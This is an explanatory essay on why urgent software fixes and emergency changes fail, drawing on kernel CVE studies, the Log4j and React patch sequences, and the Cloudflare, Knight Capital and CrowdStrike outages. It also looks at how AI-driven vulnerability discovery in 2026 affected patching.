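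Frequent releases differ from emergencies, which are harder to plan for because the team doesn't choose when they begin. In *Releasing Fast and Slow*, Kula, Rastogi and colleagues (2019) found that software on a rapid release schedule at the bank ING tended to have higher test coverage and lower average complexity. Castelluccio and colleagues report that Khomh and others compared Firefox versions from before and after Mozilla shortened its release cycle and found no significant increase in bugs. Routinely releasing software quickly therefore need not lower its quality.

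### How to separate haste from difficulty

The measured evidence supports the claims that developers tend to test urgent fixes less and that more testing might have revealed some of the regressions in uplifted Firefox patches. The broader claim that pressure makes people write or review code badly rests mostly on practitioners' accounts. Fatigue complicates the question, since emergencies can keep people working at night, and the 22 measures in the Mozilla studies don't include what time developers wrote their patches or how long they had been awake.

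An experiment could keep difficulty constant by randomly assigning developers to two groups and giving both the same bugs, such as the 110 reproducible cases in HotBugs.jar. One group would get an hour for each bug and the other a day. The experimenters would then run tests that neither group had seen and search the repairs for variants and new weaknesses. Volunteers in a laboratory would not feel the pressure of a real outage, so the experiment might underestimate the harm.

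A company could run a randomized trial to measure how shorter testing affects real patches. Mozilla, for example, could approve useful but non-critical patches for uplift, then randomly choose which to release at once and which to test for two more weeks. It would need about 1,060 patches in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the regression rate from 8% to 5%. Firefox developers made 2,614 requests for Beta uplifts in two years, so a trial of this size would be slow but possible. It would have to exclude the most severe bugs, because nobody could justify delaying those fixes at random.

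Researchers could use release dates to study how urgency affects fixes for severe bugs. A bug reported two days before a release forces a hurried decision, while a similar bug reported two weeks earlier leaves time to test. If the report date has little to do with how hard the bug is to fix, comparing the two groups would come close to a randomized trial. Researchers would have to check that assumption, since the mix of bugs may change as a release approaches. They would also have to examine both groups equally closely and for equally long after the fixes, or the extra attention that emergencies attract would distort the comparison.

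## What mistakes turn a hurried fix into a new fault?

If haste makes fixes worse, it does so through ordinary programming mistakes that a team with more time might have caught. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* sorts these mistakes into three kinds: developers treat the symptom instead of the cause, miss the same fault in similar code, or make a new logical error in the repair. The study covers 26 failed security fixes in the Linux kernel, found by searching 17 bug trackers and vulnerability databases for the words "incomplete" and "incorrect". The first fix left part of the original fault unrepaired in 11 cases and was wrong or created a new fault in the other 15.

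Most of the patches were small. The average first fix changed two or three files, added 33 lines and removed 11, and a few large patches raise those averages. Small patches can therefore still be faulty, but the study has no comparison group of successful fixes, and at Mozilla the faulty patches tended to be the larger ones. The researchers also didn't record how quickly anyone worked, so their cases show how fixes fail but not whether more time would have prevented the failures.

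### Treating the symptom

Programmers often write assertions, which are lines that stop a program when an assumption turns out to be false. The kernel vulnerability CVE-2017-5986 was a crash at one of these lines, and the developers' first fix removed the assertion. The situation that caused the crash could still arise, but now the kernel kept running and could free the same piece of memory twice.

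Freeing memory makes it available for reuse, so after a double free the kernel may give the same memory to two tasks, and each can overwrite the other's data. This new vulnerability is listed as CVE-2017-6353. The developers' second repair took a different approach and avoided both problems.

A crash report shows the line where a program stopped, which may be far from the mistake that caused the crash. In another of the kernel cases, CVE-2015-6937, the kernel crashed because it tried to use a reference that pointed to nothing. The first fix handled that reference incorrectly. The correct fix added a lock, which stops two parts of the kernel from using the same data at the same time, so the real fault was one of timing. Yin and colleagues found that 39% of fixes for timing faults were incorrect.

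A fix for a symptom can waste more time than it saves. The kernel researchers note that developers typically have to undo such a fix before they can write a proper one.

### Missing the same fault elsewhere

Sometimes developers understand the cause but don't find every place where it occurs. Linux supports many filesystems, which are ways of organising stored files, and several contain similar code. The fix for CVE-2016-7097 corrected a fault in a number of filesystems but left it in tmpfs, which keeps its files in memory. The omission was recorded as CVE-2017-5551, and a second fix made the same correction in tmpfs.

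This mistake is easy to make when there are many places to remember. The kernel runs on many processor designs and has separate versions of some code for each. A June 2017 fix for CVE-2017-1000364 had to change the code for 12 designs. If a developer had an independent 95% chance of remembering each one, the chance of remembering all 12 would be about 54%.

The developers covered all 12. But in 2018, others added support for a processor design called NDS32 by reusing existing code, and the new code contained the old fault. The study counts the 2017 repair as incomplete, which seems harsh, because nobody could have patched code that wasn't in the kernel yet.

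Drivers for digital television receivers are a clearer case. They send short control messages, each with room for six bytes. Some drivers accepted lengths of up to 15, so a long message could spill into neighbouring memory. The patch for CVE-2015-9289 corrected the limit in several drivers, but at least five others had no length check. Another rejected anything over four bytes, although five and six are valid lengths. Maintainers later added the missing checks in an ordinary patch without requesting a new CVE number.

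The researchers found the NDS32 and television cases with the help of a program that compares patches. If a fix repeats the same change in several places, a person can check for similar places that the fix missed. The researchers applied this method to the fixes for 1,615 kernel vulnerabilities and found only these two new cases. The method can't detect a misunderstood cause or a logical error.

Searching for code that resembles the first patch also can't find every omission. The kernel researchers describe a study by Park and others of the programming tool Eclipse and Mozilla's software. Some fixes in those projects were incomplete because developers forgot to update copied code, handled conditions badly or left code reorganisation unfinished. In 14% to 15% of cases, the later patch differed substantially from the first in both its location and its links to the surrounding code. A search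 based on the first patch would probably have missed those places.

Developers also forget things when they aren't rushing. In *An Empirical Study of Quick Remedy Commits*, Wen, Nagy and colleagues (2020) studied cases in which a programmer committed a change and then corrected or completed it within five minutes. They collected 1,577 candidates from 1,497 Java projects, checked a random 500 by hand and confirmed 458. Some of the follow-ups repaired bug fixes, but many completed new features or tidied code.

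| What the quick follow-up did | Commits |
|---|---|
| Added something missing from the first commit | 165 |
| Fixed a bug that the first commit had introduced | 79 |
| Repaired a problem with building the program | 68 |
| Undid the first commit | 58 |
| Corrected documentation | 49 |
| Tidied the code | 39 |

In one project, a developer added a message announcing that the program had reset a missing value to its default, but forgot to write the code that reset it. The proportions in the table may not be typical, because Wen and colleagues included only commits whose messages mentioned the previous commit. Their five-minute limit also selects for mistakes that are easy to notice. They cite a finding by Park and others that 22% to 33% of bugs needed more than one fix attempt, which means many omissions are not fixed within five minutes.

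### Making a new error in the repair

A developer can also understand the fault, find the right place to fix it and still write the wrong code, as happened with the fix for CVE-2010-4163. A kernel function looped through a list of memory segments and could not safely handle any with a length of zero. The developers added a check to reject such segments, but they placed it after an instruction that could end the loop early. When the loop ended early, it skipped the check. The follow-up fix, for CVE-2010-4668, moved the check ahead of that instruction.

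The added lines were in the wrong place relative to an older line. A hurried reviewer could easily miss this error because the added lines looked correct on their own.

In another case, a security fix gave attackers a way to shut a program down. A helper program for Linux machines running on Microsoft's virtualisation system accepted messages without checking who had sent them (CVE-2012-2669). The developers added a check on the sender, but combined it with an existing check that shut the program down after a failed read, so a message from the wrong sender also shut it down. The fix for this new flaw (CVE-2012-5532) separated the two checks, so that the program ignored unwanted messages and kept running.

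Other repairs introduced faults in the way the kernel managed memory. The fix for CVE-2011-1083 created new data structures and didn't release all of them, which let an attacker make the system unusable (a denial-of-service flaw). Because of a typo, the fix for CVE-2005-4881 cleared one field of a data structure twice and never cleared the field next to it, which could then leak old data from memory. Nobody corrected this for 1,564 days (more than four years), whereas most of the incomplete kernel fixes came to light within 50 to 200 days.

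### Why the tests pass

As in the web shop example, a test that only repeats the originally reported failure can miss all three kinds of mistake. A tester who resends the overlong message to a driver with a corrected limit will see it rejected, but will learn nothing about the drivers next to it. To find the remaining faults, the tester would have to try other drivers, message lengths and routes through the code.

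Schneier on Security's *On Vulnerability-Adjacent Vulnerabilities* (2021) quotes press coverage of a talk in which Stone explained why vendors often skip this wider search. She suggested that most security teams have limited time and resources, and that teams with the wrong priorities check only the exact vulnerability they are fixing. In her example, attackers exploited at least five zero-days of the same type in Microsoft software in quick succession. Some of Microsoft's patches didn't fix the flaw they targeted. Others stopped the known attack, but attackers could get around them by changing a line or two of code.

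Working on unfamiliar code probably makes the problem worse, as Yin and colleagues suspected, because a developer new to a file may not know which neighbouring functions rely on the same assumptions.

### Log4j: four releases in December 2021

Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to log their activity. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, and thousands of other software packages include it. Log4j could replace placeholders in a log entry, called lookups, with other values. One type of lookup used JNDI, a Java feature that could fetch data from another computer, including code that Log4j would then run. An attacker who could get text into a program's log could therefore take over the program. This flaw, CVE-2021-44228, became known as Log4Shell.

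According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw on 24 November, and Apache's developers added a fix to their public code on 5 December. On 9 December, the engineer warned them that people were discussing the flaw on the Chinese messaging service WeChat. Reports of attacks followed, and Apache released the fix earlier than planned.

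Version 2.15.0, released on 10 December, limited the dangerous JNDI connections to the local machine by default. According to Apache Logging Services' *Security* page, this fix was incomplete in certain non-default configurations. Programs can attach information such as a user's login name to each log entry, and some configurations inserted this information using a lookup. An attacker who controlled the information could still get a harmful lookup into the log, a flaw recorded as CVE-2021-45046.

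The Apache Software Foundation's *Apache Log4j CVEs* initially described the remaining flaw as a denial-of-service risk. It also warned that turning off message lookups, an earlier workaround, did not help. Apache Logging Services now rates the flaw critical, at 9.0 out of 10, because researchers showed that it could let attackers run code in some environments. Users who had postponed the second update because of the first description had underestimated their risk.

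Log4j 2.16.0, released on 13 December, switched JNDI off by default. It still allowed a lookup to refer to itself, so in some non-default configurations an attacker could make Log4j expand the same lookup repeatedly until the program crashed (CVE-2021-45105).

Version 2.17.0 stopped Log4j from expanding lookups inside other lookups while it processed log entries. According to Apache Log4j's release announcement, it also removed LDAP, which was central to the original attack, from the protocols that JNDI could use. One flaw remained, CVE-2021-44832, in a component that writes logs to a database, but attackers could exploit it only if they already had permission to change the logging configuration.

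**Version 2.17.1** closed that route at the end of December by restricting the addresses the database component could use. (Apache's current security page gives 2.17.0 as the fixed version, but the Board and an older Apache Log4j page both give 2.17.1.)

Users who wanted every fix had to upgrade four times in under three weeks. It isn't certain that haste caused the gap in 2.15.0. The Board found that Apache had a well-established process for vetting, testing and approving code, and nobody knows whether the original schedule would have exposed the problem. The first release made a narrow repair by restricting a dangerous feature, and the second made a broader one by turning the feature off by default. The broader repair is safer because it doesn't depend on the developers anticipating every route an attacker's text might take.

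### React: the repair that held and the one that didn't

React is a widely used toolkit for building websites, and its Server Components run on the website's server. In December 2025, React's developers announced a flaw in Server Components with the maximum severity score of 10. The server rebuilt data from incoming requests without adequate checks, so an attacker could run code on it without logging in. According to RodHat's *React2Shell CVE-2025-55182* (2026), a researcher reported the flaw on 29 November, a fix existed by 1 December, and the public advisory followed on 3 December.

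React (2025) stated that this very fast fix still prevented attackers from running code. But researchers trying to get around it found two other flaws in the same packages. One, CVE-2025-55183, could reveal parts of a website's source code. The other, CVE-2025-55184, let an attacker trap the server in an endless loop.

The fix for the endless loop was less successful. The React team confirmed the problem on 6 December, wrote a first fix the next day and verified its patches by 10 December. It published them on 11 December and found a case the same day that the patches did not cover, recorded as CVE-2025-67779. Vercel's *React Server Components security update* explains that the first version did not stop the attack for all types of request data. Researchers then found further cases, and the team released more patches on 26 January 2026 under CVE-2026-23864.

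Similar problems continued. *CVE-2026-23869* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), describes a denial-of-service flaw in the January versions that could keep a server's processor busy for up to a minute. In May, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-23870* (2026) listed another denial-of-service flaw in still newer versions. INCIBE doesn't attribute either flaw to a faulty earlier fix.

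Denial-of-service vulnerabilities may be especially hard to fix completely, because there are many ways to waste a server's time or memory. Blocking one endless loop leaves other loops and resource-heavy operations untouched. These vulnerabilities were also the most common type among the incomplete kernel fixes, but that may just be because they are common in the kernel. The researchers didn't compare the share of denial-of-service vulnerabilities among incomplete fixes with the share among all kernel vulnerabilities.

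The React flaw also led to an outage at Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, while the company was shielding its customers from the flaw.

### Bad patches or closer attention?

The React team offers a more reassuring explanation for such sequences. When a critical flaw becomes public, researchers examine the nearby code and try to get past the fix, and they find faults that might otherwise have stayed hidden for years. The team therefore calls further disclosures "generally a sign of a healthy response cycle" and cites Log4j as another example.

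Two questions help to test this explanation: whether the later flaw existed before the first emergency patch, and whether the developers say that an earlier fix was incomplete. The table applies the second question to the follow-up flaws in both cases. It includes a code-execution flaw in React Server Components from October 2026, which The Hacker News' *Next.js Ships Out-of-Band Patch for Two Critical RCE Flaws* (2026) does not connect to the earlier ones.

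| Follow-up flaw | Possible effect | Did an incomplete fix leave it open? |
|---|---|---|
| Log4j, CVE-2021-45046 | Attacker runs code | Yes |
| Log4j, CVE-2021-45105 | Program crashes | Not according to Apache |
| Log4j, CVE-2021-44832 | Attacker with access to the configuration runs code | Not according to Apache |
| React, CVE-2025-55183 | Source code leaks | Not according to React |
| React, CVE-2025-55184 | Server hangs | Not according to React |
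| React, CVE-2025-67779 | Server hangs | Yes |
| React, CVE-2026-23864 | Server crashes or slows down | Yes |
| React, CVE-2026-23869 | Server slows down | Unclear |
| React, CVE-2026-23870 | Server crashes or slows down | Unclear |
| React, October 2026 | Attacker runs code | Unclear |

All ten flaws affect versions older than the first emergency patch, so none of them is a new hole that the patch created, unlike the double free in the Linux kernel. Closer attention is a good explanation for the discovery of at least four. CVE-2021-44832 is particularly weak evidence of a bad fix, because Apache now treats people who can edit the configuration as trusted and would no longer accept such a report as a vulnerability.

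The other three "yes" cases differ because their fixes were incomplete. Attention explains only why someone found the gaps so soon. Whether CVE-2021-45105 belongs with them depends on the standard. Apache's developers had set out to stop attackers from running code and had not promised to make lookups safe in every respect. Under Google's stricter definition, a complete patch also covers every variant of a flaw, but a crash from endless repetition is arguably a separate flaw in the same feature.

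Incomplete fixes also happen outside famous emergencies. In late 2025, Log4j's developers repaired a medium-severity flaw in which the library failed to check the identity of the server receiving its logs. Users could turn the check on in two ways, and the fix worked for only one of them. Apache Logging Services credits seven people with reporting the gap. Log4j's developers made a similar mistake in 2026, when they corrected the way one component wrote certain numbers but missed a second piece of code that did the same job. These were routine repairs, so urgency can't fully explain why developers miss code. However, Log4j does pay researchers who find flaws, and it has attracted unusual attention since 2021.

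A team that publishes an urgent fix can expect researchers and attackers to study it, so it makes sense to keep looking for variants of the flaw after the release. React's developers themselves found CVE-2025-67779, which bypassed their patch, on the same day they published the patch.

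## How does an emergency change bring down a running service?

A team can write correct code and still take a service offline by the way it delivers a change or responds to a fault. Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025 began when the company tried to protect customers from the React flaw. Visitors reach its customers' websites through Cloudflare's servers, so when those servers fail, nobody can reach a site even if the site's own servers are working.

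### Cloudflare: two changes by two routes

Cloudflare's firewall holds part of each incoming request in memory while it checks for attacks. According to Cloudflare (2025), this buffer held 128 kilobytes, but websites built with Next.js, a React-based framework, accept requests of up to a megabyte by default. An attacker could presumably have put harmful data beyond the part the firewall checked. Engineers therefore began raising the buffer limit to one megabyte in a staged rollout.

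During the rollout, Cloudflare's engineers noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules couldn't handle the larger buffer. Nobody needed the tool at that moment and it had no effect on customers' traffic, so they turned it off. They made this second change through Cloudflare's global configuration system, which had no staged rollout and sent new settings to every server within seconds.

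The tool depended on a firewall rule with the action "execute", which makes the server run another set of rules, in this case the test rules. Most rules take a simple action, such as blocking or logging a request. To disable the "execute" rule, the engineers used a killswitch, a feature flag for turning off rules that misbehave. They followed the standard procedure, but nobody had applied the killswitch to an "execute" rule before.

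The servers skipped the rule as intended. Later code then tried to read the results of every "execute" rule, including the skipped one, and stopped with an error because those results didn't exist. This bug had been in the code for many years. It affected only customers still using Cloudflare's older proxy software (the program that passes requests along) with a particular set of firewall rules, but those customers accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare served.

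The new setting went out at 08:47 UTC and reached the whole network by 08:48. Automated alerts followed at 08:50. Engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and traffic was back to normal a minute later, 25 minutes after the outage began. Sending out the two settings took about two minutes in total, so people spent most of the outage working out what was wrong and undoing it. In *Code Orange* (2025), a recovery plan published two weeks later, Cloudflare admits that its own security systems had kept staff from the tools they needed.

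Haste only partly explains the outage. Engineers released the urgent change carefully. The outage came from a second change, switching off an unneeded tool, which wasn't urgent in itself and could have been made gradually if the configuration system had allowed it. The emergency mattered because it led engineers to use the killswitch in a way that nobody had tried.

A staged rollout would probably have limited the damage, because every affected website failed at once and the first few servers would have shown the problem. Cloudflare already knew about this weakness from an outage on 18 November, which lasted about two hours and ten minutes. Cloudflare (2025) traced that outage to a bug in how it generated a data file for detecting bots. The file's update was automatic and routine, but it too had gone to the whole network at once. The company had planned changes to prevent a repeat but had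 not finished them by 5 December. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, a software industry newsletter, described the December change as seemingly innocent but global.

#### What Cloudflare promised and delivered

On the day of the outage, Cloudflare froze all changes to its network. It promised gradual releases and quick rollbacks for configuration, better emergency access for staff, and software that would keep passing traffic when it received a faulty configuration file. In its plan of 19 December, Cloudflare set a deadline of the end of March 2026 and said the gradual process would cover all production systems. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) reported on 1 May that the work was complete.

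Cloudflare says it now releases its internal configuration changes gradually "in most cases". Its new system, Snapstone, packages each change, monitors the servers' health as the change spreads, and reverses it automatically if something breaks. Where possible, servers that can't read a new configuration go back to the last one that worked. Cloudflare also set up backup access to 18 important internal services, and more than 200 employees practised using such emergency routes in a drill on 7 April.

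If no working configuration is available, the software either lets traffic through with reduced functions (failing open) or blocks it (failing closed), depending on the product. Failing open is risky in a security emergency. If the firewall had failed open on 5 December, websites would have stayed online, but any that had not yet patched React might have lost their protection for 25 minutes. A shop that had installed the patch would prefer this to an outage, while a bank that hadn't might choose to go offline.

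Cloudflare concludes that these measures would have prevented both outages. That is believable because it designed them with those outages in mind, but it is weaker evidence that they would prevent failures that start in other ways. Cloudflare reported that on 22 January 2026, while the work was under way, an automated routing configuration error caused a router in Miami to leak internet routes.

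### Knight Capital: removing the code that worked

Cloudflare ended its outage by reversing the emergency change that had caused it, but a reversal made things worse at Knight Capital, a US stockbroking firm. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets, investigated and set out its findings in *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

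Knight had written new code for a trading programme that the New York Stock Exchange was to launch on 1 August 2012. The code ran on eight servers that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. The new code reused a marker on incoming orders that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it. In 2005, Knight moved the code that signalled to Power Peg that an order was complete, and did not test the function again. If anything activated Power Peg after that, it would keep sending orders to the market even after it had bought or sold enough.

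Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight, and nobody checked. The staged installation probably couldn't have revealed the error, because the trading programme had not started and there were no orders yet. When the orders arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly, but on the eighth they activated Power Peg.

Knight's technicians looked for the cause while the servers kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, presumably because it was the most recent change. Incoming orders still carried the marker, which now activated Power Peg on those servers too. The rollback would have been safe only if no orders carried the marker. If the orders were spread evenly across the servers, the removal would have increased the share of orders affected from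 one in eight to all of them.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to some four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ultimately lost more than $460 million. The SEC found that removing the code "worsened the problem" but gave only the total loss, so the cost of that step is unknown.

Disconnecting the servers from the market would have stopped the trading even if no one understood the fault. The SEC (2013) criticised Knight for having no clear guidance on when to do this. It also found that an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning Power Peg before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings.

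Knight had also missed an earlier warning. In October 2011, one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved but did not consider whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. The SEC criticised Knight for preventing only the specific problem that had occurred, much as Stone criticised vendors for blocking only the known attack.

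### CrowdStrike: a fast route for routine updates

A routine update, not an emergency fix, caused CrowdStrike's outage of 19 July 2024. The company sells security software that works deep inside Windows, where an error can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update to this software. New versions of the program went first to CrowdStrike's own staff and then to early adopters, and other customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Files describing suspicious behaviour to look for skipped these stages because CrowdStrike wanted to respond quickly to new attacks. The update that caused the outage was of this second kind.

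The crash happened because the files could refer to 21 pieces of information about what a computer was doing, but the program supplied only 20. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) says that the tests and all earlier files had accepted any value for the 21st item, so the program never had to look it up. One of the new instructions required a specific value, so the program tried to read an item that wasn't there, and Windows crashed. An automatic check had passed the new file because the check was also written for 21 items.

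CrowdStrike said it trusted the new instructions partly because it had released four earlier sets of the same type without trouble. Cloudflare's killswitch also had a good record. These records were little evidence that the new uses were safe, because none of the earlier uses had reached the faulty code.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected computers that came online later but didn't repair those that had already crashed. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total, and describes how Microsoft published instructions for repairing them by hand. It took until 29 July for about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations to come back online. Cloudflare could recover much faster because its servers could still receive a corrected setting.

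The company has since introduced staged releases for these files. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) adds that the software can now detect repeated crashes and recover by itself, and that customers can delay updates or stay on a particular version. Customers who delay updates will wait longer for protection against new attacks.

CrowdStrike and Cloudflare had both applied stricter release procedures to program code than to configuration. Configuration can decide which parts of a program run, so CrowdStrike's statement that the faulty file was configuration data and "not code" is true but not very reassuring. A company may build a fast release route for emergencies and then use it for routine changes too. Cloudflare concluded that instant delivery is often useful but "rarely necessary".

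### Why a service can stay down after the cause has gone

Reversing a bad change does not always bring a service back. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) describes metastable failures, in which a temporary problem overloads a system and the system's own reaction keeps it overloaded after the problem is gone.

*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of a server that can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives 9.5. If a user's program gets no answer within nine seconds, it sends the request again, up to three times. In a simulation, the rate of new requests rose to 20 a second for 200 seconds and then returned to 9.5. The queue of waiting requests was still full 600 seconds later.

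The server takes about ten seconds to work through 100 waiting requests, so a new request at the back of the queue gets its answer a second too late. The server keeps working on requests that the senders have given up on, while their retries join the queue. If every attempt fails, each original request becomes four, and the server receives up to 38 requests a second. Without retries, it would handle half a request more each second than it received and clear a queue of 100 in about 200 seconds.

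Alvaro and colleagues found that limiting new requests to eight a second let the simulated server recover quickly. This limit turns away roughly one user in six for a while. An operator who only looks for a bug may find none left to fix.

Restarting part of a system can also cause this kind of failure. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, describe a database that can answer 300 requests a second. A cache, which stores recent answers, can handle 90% of requests, so the whole system can serve 3,000 a second. If engineers restart the cache during an incident and it comes back empty, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can handle. It then answers too slowly to refill the cache, so the overload continues.

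Brooker (2021), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, quotes Bronson and colleagues' view that the real cause is this feedback loop, not its trigger. Many triggers can start the same loop, so a team that fixes only the latest one remains at risk. Cloudflare's outage and Knight's losses don't fit this pattern. Cloudflare's service returned as soon as engineers reversed the setting, and Knight's router was sending unwanted orders because of a bug, not overload.

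### How often changes and repairs are to blame

Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports from cloud providers and smaller companies and found 21 metastable failures, though some reports were too vague for them to be certain. They also studied one case from inside Twitter, which brought the total to 22 failures at 11 organisations. The table gives their main figures for the 21 public cases.

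| Feature | Approximate share |
|---|---|
| Engineers' errors, such as faulty code, faulty configuration or undetected bugs, as a trigger | 45% |
| A sudden increase in load as a trigger | 35% |
| More than one trigger | 45% |
| Retries kept the failure going | Over 50% |
| Engineers reduced the load directly to recover | Over 55% |

The 45% for engineers' errors includes old bugs that a surge in traffic exposed, so it is not the share of failures caused by changes. It also doesn't apply to outages in general, because the study covers only one type. Even so, Huang and colleagues attribute at least four of the 15 major AWS outages in the decade before their study to this type of failure.

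In July 2021, engineers at Microsoft's cloud service Azure rushed out code without proper testing just before a long holiday weekend. A bug made some background tasks use more processing power. Traffic was low over the weekend, so the gradual release may not have revealed the problem, and the service became overloaded when people returned to work. In a 2013 incident at Google, engineers skipped the testing phase and released a faulty configuration.

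Repairs made after one incident can also worsen the next. After an outage in 2013, engineers at the music service Spotify added detailed logging to the code that handled failed requests, hoping to find the cause. When load surged again less than two months later, the logging added work to every retry, which slowed the system and caused still more retries. In 2014, servers for an AWS database stopped retrying their requests to an overloaded service and stopped working. Engineers decided that the servers should keep retrying in future, which could make the next overload worse. A year later, endless retries contributed to an outage of another AWS database, but Huang and colleagues do not say that the earlier decision led to it.

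Engineers considered these changes carefully and made them after the emergency was over, so more time alone would not have prevented them. The engineers had misunderstood why the system stayed down. Huang and colleagues do not count how many attempted repairs made an ongoing outage worse. They mention a study by Gunawi and others of almost 600 public outage reports, which observed that the recovery process itself is often faulty, but they give no percentage. So there is good evidence that emergency repairs can prolong an outage, but very little about how often they do.

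### What postmortems leave out

Huang and colleagues found that large cloud providers publish postmortems partly because they are accountable to many paying customers, and that the reports vary in format and detail. Minor incidents often stay private. The failure at Twitter triggered internal alerts but was far from causing an outage, and the study includes it because some of the researchers worked there.

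A quick report may also be incomplete. Cloudflare published its account of the December outage on the same day and later amended it to clarify the role of the testing tool. In the first version, Cloudflare said that engineers had identified the problem shortly after the change, but readers learned only from the plan two weeks later that access controls had slowed the repair. The SEC's order on Knight is more independent, but the SEC was investigating whether Knight had broken a rule on market controls, so it concentrated on missing procedures rather than on what the technicians believed at the time.

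Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were. Knight's 97 emails stand out now that everyone knows what Power Peg did, but staff who did not normally read such messages had no particular reason to notice them. Cloudflare says the coding rules it has since written would have stopped both of its outages before release, but people might not have thought of those rules beforehand. Bronson and colleagues note that metastable failures are much easier to explain afterwards than to predict.

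Postmortems also contain little information about emergency changes that work. Cloudflare said it had used the killswitch successfully in several earlier incidents but didn't say how many. Nobody outside the company can therefore tell whether the killswitch is worth using without a staged rollout. It would be if it had prevented 200 outages and caused one, but the case would be much weaker if it had prevented only three short ones.

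## Do AI-found flaws and AI-written patches make the problem better or worse?

AI now finds many software flaws and writes some of the patches for them. This could affect how often fixes fail, because developers have more flaws to repair at once and an AI's patch may be better or worse than a person's.

### More flaws, but not as many more emergencies

By mid-November 2026, the year's count of new vulnerabilities had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) takes this figure from the security company VulnCheck, which says researchers found most of the flaws with the help of AI. Attackers exploit about 1.4% of vulnerabilities, a share that has barely changed, so the doubled total means roughly twice as many exploited flaws.

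Other counts of exploited flaws are much lower. The US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities gained just over 200 entries by 10 November, about 0.2% of the year's new CVEs. Google's researchers counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig (2026). The monthly rate therefore rose by about two thirds. Over the same eight months, new vulnerabilities per month doubled, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August.

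Microsoft's monthly updates show the difference between volume and urgency more clearly. A year ago the company fixed about 100 flaws a month. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that it fixed more than 1,400 in October 2026. By November the year's total had passed 5,100. The table also draws on the site's reports for July (*Microsoft Patches a Record 570 Security Flaws*), August (*Microsoft Plugs Nearly 400 Security Holes*), September (*Microsoft Plugs Nearly 1,000 Security Holes*) and November (*Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*).

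| Month in 2026 | Flaws fixed | Critical flaws | Flaws already under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | 570 | Nearly 60 | 3 |
| August | 398 | 42 | 1 |
| September | 974 | 113 | 2 |
| October | Over 1,400 | At least 78 | 1 |
| November | 1,093 | 63 | 1 |

The number of flaws under attack did not rise with the number of fixes. Satnam Narang of the security company Tenable told Krebs on Security that AI is "creating larger haystacks, but it isn't finding more needles". In *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, Abdullahi (2026) therefore advises companies to decide what to patch first based on known attacks, their own exposure and the effect on their business.

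Large batches can still make urgent fixes riskier. Windows updates generally bundle many changes, so a company that needs one fix today has to install hundreds of others with it. Companies also have to test updates with the other software they use, and Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra describes teams working evenings and weekends to keep up.

Waiting to patch has also become more dangerous. Google's researchers found that attackers are getting better at using AI to examine patches and work out the flaws they fix. In May, attackers began exploiting a flaw in Drupal, a program for running websites, two days after its developers released the patch, according to Risky Business' *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs*. It isn't known whether those attackers used AI.

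### September 2026: a record update breaks three features

Microsoft released fixes for 974 flaws on 8 September. Three days later, it acknowledged problems with Remote Desktop Services, which let people use a Windows computer from another machine. Muncaster (2026), in *Microsoft Releases Emergency Patch to Fix RDS Vulnerability*, reports that connections could fail after several minutes and that some servers froze while people were signing in. The Windows Update page, where users would look for a repair, could also freeze. Administrators could apply a setting as a temporary workaround.

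The update also caused two unrelated problems. Hyper-V, which runs virtual computers inside Windows, could no longer share folders with some Linux systems. This affected users of Anthropic's Claude Cowork and other programs. Some USB audio devices failed when playing sound over several channels, according to Windows Central's *Windows 11 just received another emergency update*.

On 14 September, Microsoft released an unscheduled (out-of-band) update to repair all three problems. By the next day it had issued six emergency patches for failures caused by the September release. Some may contain the same repair for different versions of Windows, so there may be fewer than six separate faults.

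The original update was a scheduled release, and the emergency fixes came afterward to repair the problems it caused. The case is still relevant to rushed fixes because each new emergency created by a bad routine update needs its own quick repair.

### November 2026: a crash that waits for a timer

Microsoft's November hotpatch for Windows Server 2025, an update that needs no restart, could crash the servers that installed it. According to KBY Technologies' *Windows Server 2025 Hotpatch KB5138318 Fixes IPv6 Crash*, this could happen only if the server accepted network settings announced by a router and had a route with an expiry time under IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses. When the route expired, Windows could stop with an error.

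Microsoft released an emergency hotpatch on 25 November. WinFuture's *Windows Server 2025* (2026) also describes the crashes as a side effect of an earlier patch. Microsoft hasn't said how many servers crashed, but the number was probably small. Windows Server 2025 runs on only about 7% of the servers that the company Lansweeper monitors, and many of those would not meet both conditions.

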